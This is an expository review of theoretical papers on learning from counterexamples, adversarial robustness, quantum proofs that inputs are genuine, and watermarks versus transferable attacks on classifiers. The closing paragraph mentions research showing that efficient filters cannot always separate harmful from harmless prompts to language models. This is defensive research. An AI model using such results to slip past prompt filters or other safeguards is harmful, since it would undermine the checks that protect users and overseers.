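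One half of the conjecture seems to hold. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) considers a learner who predicts the labels of n random points on a sphere one by one and sees the true label after each guess. The labels come from a linear classifier in d dimensions. After t labels, the next guess is wrong with probability of order at least d/t, so the learner makes at least order d·log n mistakes in total. An EQ-learner can play this game by predicting with its current proposal until it errs, because its first error on a random stream is the kind of counterexample the teacher would give. If it reaches risk 1/n after q queries, it makes only about q mistakes, so q must be at least of order d·log n. Setting ε = 1/n, any EQ-learner therefore needs at least order d·log(1/ε) queries to reach risk ε on this class when ε is small.

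### How much the learner saves

The separation is exponential in the sense that a power of log(1/ε) replaces 1/ε, but the advantage appears only at extremely small errors. Głuch and Urbanke don't calculate where the two bounds cross. Ignoring constants, log₂⁹(1/ε) is smaller than 1/ε only when ε is below about 4·10^−16. At ε = 2^−20, or about one in a million, log₂⁹(1/ε) is 20⁹, or 512 billion, while 1/ε is about one million.

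With the constants included, the algorithm's formula gives B = 109 at the same ε, and the proof guarantees the target only after more than a million rounds, each with its own large batch of queries. The algorithm may do far better than this, since nobody tried to make these upper bounds small. The conjectured bound would be useful at ordinary error levels. At ε = 2^−20, for each unit of d, it would be 20 queries, compared with about a million examples.

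The d/ε figure for random examples is a worst case, and Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that the separation does not occur for every distribution. For example, if the data consist of ten equally likely inputs, a learner sees all of them after about 29 random examples on average, and its error is then zero, below any ε. With counterexamples it would need at most ten, but this saving does not grow as ε shrinks.

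The theorem also counts only what the learner receives. A teacher who doesn't already know where the classifier errs has to find mistakes by testing it on labelled examples, which takes about 1/ε examples per mistake when the risk is ε. Suppose that in the threshold example each counterexample exactly halves the risk, starting from 1. The teacher then needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 labelled examples to find the ten counterexamples, about as many as a PAC learner would have used. The general algorithm would need many more. Near the end, a single round uses on the order of d·B⁴ counterexamples to a classifier with risk close to ε. Finding them would take on the order of d·B⁴/ε labelled examples, more than PAC learning needs in total.

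EQ-learning therefore makes most sense where mistakes are found anyway. Braverman and colleagues have in mind a deployed language model whose users flag bad answers. But the theorem's algorithm would be hard to use there, because it needs feedback on classifiers it has deliberately made worse. At ε = 2^−20, these make up 55 of the 56 classifiers that the learner proposes in each round, although Głuch and Urbanke describe them in the preprint as an occasional extra.

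### Boosting other learning algorithms

A bound that depends on d is of little use for neural networks, which often have many more parameters than training examples and still learn well. Głuch and Urbanke therefore give a second version of the theorem, which treats their algorithm as a form of boosting. Boosting combines many moderately accurate classifiers into a very accurate one by concentrating on the inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

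The algorithm uses the VC-dimension d only to guarantee that order d examples reduce the error to 1/16. Any other learning method can be used for this step. If the method needs Q examples to reach an error of 1/16, the boosted version needs Q times a power of log(1/ε) to reach an error of ε. This saves queries whenever the number of random examples the method needs on its own grows faster than that power as ε shrinks. Głuch and Urbanke think this is plausible, because finding a single mistake takes 1/ε random examples.

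The method must reach an error of 1/16 on every distribution that arises during boosting, which is difficult because these distributions consist largely of inputs that the previous classifiers together got wrong. A network that is 94% accurate on ordinary photographs may do much worse on a collection of the hardest ones. For the boosted version to work, the method would have to reach 1/16 on each such collection with roughly the same number of examples.

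### On-manifold adversarial training

Głuch and Urbanke also looked for support in an experiment on images. An attacker who changes individual pixels usually produces a noisy picture unlike any in the data. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made adversarial examples that stay close to realistic pictures, or "on the manifold" of the data. They trained a generative network for each class to turn a short code into a picture, then searched for a small change to the code that would make the classifier err. The result might be an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. Because such a picture could have occurred in the data, they regarded misclassifying it as an ordinary mistake and expected training on these pictures to improve accuracy.

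Stutz and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on between 250 and 40,000 pictures, using five networks for each size. One data set consisted of letters in 1,000 fonts, randomly rotated and distorted. They knew exactly how these pictures arose, so they needed no generative network. On-manifold training lowered the ordinary test error considerably on this data set, especially when there were few training pictures. The benefit was still significant on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, but diminished on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the generative networks' pictures not being realistic enough. When they searched instead for rotations, shifts and distortions that fooled the classifier, the benefit returned on both of these data sets, and it was larger than the benefit of applying such changes at random.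 This last comparison comes closest to the idea of the theorem, because both kinds of training use the same types of changes but differ in whether the changes are chosen to cause mistakes.

Głuch and Urbanke used the original code to repeat part of the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, where on-manifold training had originally helped least. On-manifold training gave a lower risk than standard training and ordinary adversarial training for most training set sizes. The success rate of on-manifold attacks also fell faster as the training set grew. They reported no error bars, because the code does not produce them, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

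Głuch and Urbanke say that the theorem confirms these findings theoretically, and that the findings confirm experimentally that the theorem also holds for neural networks. The second claim goes too far, because the theorem needs random draws from the whole error set, whereas an on-manifold attack searches near a training picture and so favours mistakes close to the training data. They acknowledge this difference and assume that it is small. They also note that the training produces a single network instead of a clipped vote.

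The experiment's sample size is also the number of original pictures, but training goes through these pictures 20 times and makes new adversarial examples as it goes, so the number of counterexamples is much larger. A test of the theorem would have to count the counterexamples and measure how their number grows as the target error shrinks. Głuch and Urbanke list a separation theorem for on-manifold training as an open problem.

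## From a cooperative adversary to cryptographic assumptions

In the NeurIPS paper, Głuch and Urbanke also apply the separation theorem to security by treating the adversary as the teacher. An attacker who fools a classifier provides a counterexample, which is what an EQ-learner needs. If the attacker keeps providing random counterexamples, the learner can use them to remove the errors that the attack depends on.

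### The adversarial learning game

In each round of the adversarial learning game, the learner sends the adversary a classifier. The adversary may draw one random example from the data, and then sends back any point, however far from the example. After the last round, the learner declares its final classifier.

The adversary is restricted for a classifier f if the points it returns for f are distributed exactly like random draws from f's error set. Suppose 70% of the images f misclassifies are aeroplanes and 30% are cats. A restricted adversary then returns an aeroplane 70% of the time, and the aeroplanes it returns are distributed like random draws from the aeroplanes f misclassifies. The same holds for cats.

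In Głuch and Urbanke's corollary, the game lasts d times a power of log(1/ε) rounds. With probability 2/3, either the learner ends up with a classifier of risk at most ε, or it has sent the adversary a classifier for which the adversary is not restricted. This follows almost directly from the theorem, because an adversary who is restricted for every classifier it sees is the teacher in EQ-learning.

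To get from here to security, we must assume that the learning task is hard. The adversary draws at most one example per round, so the whole game uses only d times a power of log(1/ε) random examples. Suppose the adversary cannot learn a classifier of risk ε from so few. Then the learner cannot end up with one either, since the adversary could have played both sides of the game in private and obtained the same classifier. So the adversary must not have been restricted for at least one of the classifiers it saw, and it saw only a power of log(1/ε) of them. Głuch and Urbanke suggest viewing this as a defence.

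Głuch and Urbanke justify the assumption by considering an adversary who has already learned the true labels almost perfectly. This adversary can compute where f is wrong and replace each input with the most similar-looking point that f misclassifies. If f's error set lies close to most of the data, f has no defense against this adversary.

They model this argument on cryptography, which bases security on problems that are too hard to compute. A 2020 paper by Sanjam Garg and colleagues had already described learning problems that an adversary with unlimited computing power can attack but one limited to polynomial time cannot. Głuch and Urbanke limit what the adversary can learn instead of how long it can compute. The analogy is incomplete, as they partly acknowledge, because the separation occurs only for some distributions, whereas a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key.

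### An adversary who repeats one mistake

An adversary that is not restricted can still be harmful. For example, an adversary might always return the same misclassified point for a given classifier. Unless the error set consists of that point alone, this adversary is not restricted, so the corollary is satisfied in the first round. But it still fools the classifier every time, and it needs to know much less than the security argument assumes because it can reuse a single mistake indefinitely.

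Correcting each mistake it receives may barely reduce the learner's risk. Random counterexamples let the threshold learner halve its risk in each round, on average. Suppose instead that the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the true threshold is 5, and the adversary always returns the lowest misclassified multiple of 0.001. Each counterexample then moves the learner's cut-off by only 0.001, so the learner needs nearly 5,000 rounds to bring its risk below 0.1%.

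The learner also cannot tell from the corollary for which of its classifiers the adversary was unrestricted. Głuch and Urbanke write that their result "does not yield a provable defense in real-world settings", and present it as a new point of view that further study might turn into such a defense.

### Proving that inputs are genuine

*Breaking a Classical Barrier for Classifying Arbitrary Test Examples in the Quantum Model* (Barooti, Głuch and Urbanke, 2023) points out that the earlier approach is limited because it requires the adversary to generate its examples at random. The paper's protocol instead requires whoever supplies the inputs to prove that the inputs come from the data distribution.

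Głuch and Urbanke start from a model that Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proposed in 2020. If a classifier makes any mistakes and must answer every input, an adversary can send only the inputs it gets wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the classifier abstain and see all the test inputs before it answers any. They measure its risk on the inputs it accepts from an adversary, and its rejection rate on inputs drawn from the data distribution. A classifier can bring the risk to zero by rejecting everything, or the rejection rate to zero by accepting everything, so the difficulty is keeping their sum low. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some tasks, any meaningful bound on the sum requires on the order of d test inputs.

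Barooti and colleagues get below order d by changing what an honest supplier, or prover, receives. The prover receives a quantum state instead of a random input x. This state contains every possible input, each with amplitude √D(x), where D(x) is the probability of x. Measuring the state gives x with probability D(x), so each state yields one ordinary sample. Before measurement, the state depends on the whole distribution, and the verifier can test it. To do so, the verifier needs a quantum circuit C that generates nearly the same state. The distribution given by C may differ from D by a small amount η in Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

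In the simplest version, the verifier has a quantum computer too. In each round, the prover sends a state and the verifier tosses a coin. On heads, the verifier measures the state and keeps the result as an input for f to classify. On tails, the verifier compares the state with a fresh one from C, using a standard circuit called the SWAP test. The test succeeds with probability

½ · (1 + (1 − h²)²),

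where h is the Hellinger distance between the prover's distribution and C's. Identical states always pass, and states with no overlap pass half the time. At the end, the verifier keeps the samples only if at least a fraction 1 − 2η² of the tests succeeded. The prover has to send each state before the coin toss, so it cannot save its good states for the tests.

For η = 0.01, the prover must pass 99.98% of the tests. If f has a risk of 1% and C is exact, a prover who sends only f's mistakes, in their natural proportions, passes only 50.5%. The protocol therefore catches the restricted adversary of the NeurIPS paper, and just as easily catches an adversary who repeats one mistake. Any samples the verifier accepts come from a distribution within order η of C's. If f tolerates small shifts in the distribution, its risk on these samples is at most a constant times R(f).

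Barooti and colleagues compare this with the bound of Goldwasser and colleagues using the task behind that bound. The task has order d equally likely inputs, and the candidate classifiers are all those that label exactly d of them positive. A circuit with order log d qubits and gates generates the distribution exactly. The protocol therefore needs only polylog(d) states, meaning a number polynomial in log d, while the classical bound is order d. The classical bound holds even for a learner who knows the distribution, so the advantage does not come from the verifier's knowledge of C. How large d must be for the advantage to appear depends on the power of the logarithm, which the theorem does not specify. For d = 1 million, log₂³ d is about 8,000, but log₂⁵ d is about 3 million, which is more than d.

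### What the quantum protocol costs

Counting one quantum state as one ordinary sample favors the protocol. A camera produces a picture, not a superposition of all possible pictures, and Barooti and colleagues do not think their method can work without superpositions. The verifier must also obtain C and a classifier that tolerates shifts during training, neither of which Goldwasser and colleagues require. Obtaining them may take additional samples.

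A verifier with only an ordinary computer can also take part, using an extension of Urmila Mahadev's 2018 method for checking a quantum computer's work. The prover first commits to a state and only then learns how to measure it. This version assumes that the prover cannot break a type of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The guarantee is also looser, with a distance of order η^(1/4) instead of η. For η = 0.0001, that is a distance of about 0.1, ignoring constants. The proof also assumes that the prover behaves the same way in every round, so it does not cover a prover who cheats only occasionally. Barooti and colleagues removed this assumption only for the verifier with a full quantum computer.

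The main theorem, which is about the ordinary verifier, has a rejection rate of 1 − Ω(1/poly(n, T, 1/η)), where T is the number of gates in C. The share of states that yield a sample is therefore guaranteed only to be at least one over some polynomial, and the proof gives a share of order η⁴ divided by a polynomial in n and T. With η = 0.1, this guarantees at most about one sample per 10,000 states, up to constants. The theorem's label for this is "low rejection rate", but it is close to the worst possible by the measure of Goldwasser and colleagues, which adds risk and rejection rate. Rejecting everything already gives a sum of 1, and the guarantee improves on that only if the bound on f's risk is smaller than the share of states that yield a sample, here about 0.01%.

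### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Without quantum states, a defender can only inspect the inputs it receives, and what it can detect depends on its computing power. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a paper that appeared at NeurIPS 2025, asked what is possible when both sides have limited computing power. They proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following, where ε is again the target error:

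- A watermark lets Alice recognise copies of her classifier. She releases an accurate classifier and prepares secret test inputs that look like ordinary data. Anyone with limited resources who has her classifier gets more than a fraction 2ε of them wrong, while someone with Alice's own resources can train from scratch and answer them well.
- An adversarial defence lets Bob release an accurate classifier and raise an alarm when he receives a suspicious batch of inputs. He usually stays silent on ordinary data. A batch from a limited attacker usually sets off the alarm or causes an error rate of at most 7ε.
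- A transferable attack is a batch of inputs that Alice prepares without seeing Bob's classifier. It looks like ordinary data to any Bob with given resources, but every such Bob gets more than a fraction 2ε of it wrong.

Głuch and colleagues measure resources by circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to carry out a computation. For a task that is learnable with size S, the theorem gives these bounds, ignoring constants:

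| What exists | Size available to its builder | Size of the opponents it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | below √S/log S |
| Adversarial defence | S | below √S/log S |
| Transferable attack | S | S |

With S = 10¹², √S/log S is about 25,000. Głuch and colleagues derive from this the rule of thumb that if an attacker has a computing budget of T, a defender with a budget of about T² can build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions.

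The proof turns the task into a zero-sum game. Alice picks a circuit that produces a classifier and some test inputs. Bob picks a circuit that receives the classifier and, with equal probability, either Alice's inputs or random ones. His circuit returns answers and may raise an alarm. On Alice's inputs, Bob wins if he answers well or raises the alarm. On random inputs, he must answer well without raising the alarm. He also wins if Alice's classifier is inaccurate. Since there are finitely many circuits of a given size, the game has an equilibrium in which each player picks a circuit at random from an optimal distribution.

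If Bob wins with probability at least 19/24 at equilibrium, his strategy gives a defence. He trains his own classifier, runs the strategy on each incoming batch, and raises an alarm if the strategy raises one or if its answers differ from his classifier's on more than a 3ε fraction of the inputs. If Bob wins less often, Alice has inputs that small circuits can neither answer well nor detect reliably. These inputs form a watermark if a Bob with more resources can answer them well after training from scratch, and a transferable attack if he cannot.

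The square root comes from the circuit size needed to play a randomized strategy. An optimal strategy might mix an enormous number of circuits of size s, but Richard Lipton and Neal Young proved in 1994 that mixing about s·log s of them does almost as well. A single circuit that contains them all has size of order s², up to logarithmic factors, so a player with size S can carry out strategies made of circuits of size about √S/log S.

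The probabilities in the formal theorem are weak. The defence is guaranteed to avoid flagging ordinary data only 13/24 of the time (54%), and it may miss a damaging batch up to 11/24 of the time (46%). Bob would get 50% for both by tossing a coin. The transferable attack has to cause the required errors only 1/8 of the time. The theorem also requires the task to be learnable with size √S/log S instead of S, and it guarantees one of the three for only a third of all input lengths n. It therefore classifies tasks, but a defender could not use its defence as it stands.

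### Transferable attacks and encryption

Głuch and colleagues constructed a task with a much stronger transferable attack. The inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the two classes. Half of the inputs are unencrypted, and half are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. Alice uses the unencrypted inputs to find the line to within an error of ε. She then picks points very close to it, encrypts them and mixes them with ordinary unencrypted points.

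Bob cannot tell that the encrypted points are close to the line, because the encryption makes them look like any others. To classify them correctly, he would have to know the line's position much more precisely than Alice does. With a circuit smaller than about 1/ε², he can only learn it to an error of about 10ε². For ε = 1%, he gets about 10% of the encrypted points wrong, and so about 5% of the whole batch, which is more than the 2% allowed. The task needs unencrypted inputs so that Alice can tell which points lie near the line, and encrypted ones so that Bob does not notice that her points lie too close to it.

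Głuch and colleagues stress that the attacker needs fewer resources than the defender. With the constants in their formal theorem, the attacker, Alice, needs a circuit of size 1,000/ε^1.3, and the attack works against defenders' circuits of size up to 1/(100ε²). Alice's circuit is smaller than that limit only when ε is below about 7·10^−8. The task also goes beyond ordinary classification, because an encrypted answer can take many valid forms. The three-way theorem therefore does not cover it, and the example does not show whether a task that the theorem does cover can have a transferable attack as its only option.

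A link in the other direction suggests that such attacks exist only for computationally complex tasks. Attack batches and ordinary batches are easy to produce and look alike to anyone with limited computing power. They are statistically far apart, however, because an accurate classifier makes many more mistakes on attack batches. Cryptographers call such a pair of distributions an EFID pair. In 1990 Oded Goldreich proved that, in the standard setting, these pairs exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. Głuch and colleagues caution that their pairs may not yield such generators, because producing the batches requires access to the task's data.

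### Defences against unlimited attackers

If the inputs have length n and the true classifier belongs to a class of VC-dimension n, a defence exists against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. The defender needs a circuit of size polynomial in n/ε. The construction builds on the work of Goldwasser and colleagues and rules out transferable attacks on these tasks.

In 2021, Głuch and Urbanke argued that limiting the adversary's power was probably unavoidable. The two positions are compatible because their classifier had to answer every input, whereas Bob may refuse. An all-powerful attacker can still find Bob's mistakes and send him only inputs he gets wrong, but such a batch differs from ordinary data, so he can raise the alarm. The alarm is a single bit for the whole batch, so Bob, unlike the classifier of Goldwasser and colleagues, cannot reject only the suspicious inputs.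 An attacker who can add inputs to a batch may therefore be able to stop Bob from answering the genuine ones.

Some tasks of bounded VC-dimension also have a watermark, so the three options do not exclude one another. But the proof covers only opponents with circuits of size at most d/100, which is ten gates for d = 1,000.

### How the papers are connected

Głuch is an author of all three papers. Barooti and colleagues cite the preprint of the NeurIPS 2021 paper. Głuch's doctoral thesis, *Quantum Protocols for ML, Physics, and Finance* (2024), presents the learning game and the quantum protocol together as two new models of adversarial robustness. Its abstract describes the game as leading to a provable defence but omits the qualification about real-world settings.

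The link from the EPFL papers to the three-way theorem is inferred. Urbanke is not among the theorem's authors, and their paper cites none of the four EPFL papers. The only work by Głuch that it cites is a 2025 preprint with Goldwasser, who hosts his postdoctoral position, according to Głuch's website. Ideas may well have carried over, since in each paper two parties exchange messages and security depends on limits to what the adversary can learn or compute. But Głuch and colleagues credit interactive proofs from the 1980s for the form of their protocol, and they cite Goldwasser's 2020 paper and Garg's, so they could have reached the same combination without the EPFL work.

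Głuch, Goldwasser and four others use cryptographic assumptions to prove that, for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The bibliography ML Anthology lists their paper for ICLR 2026.
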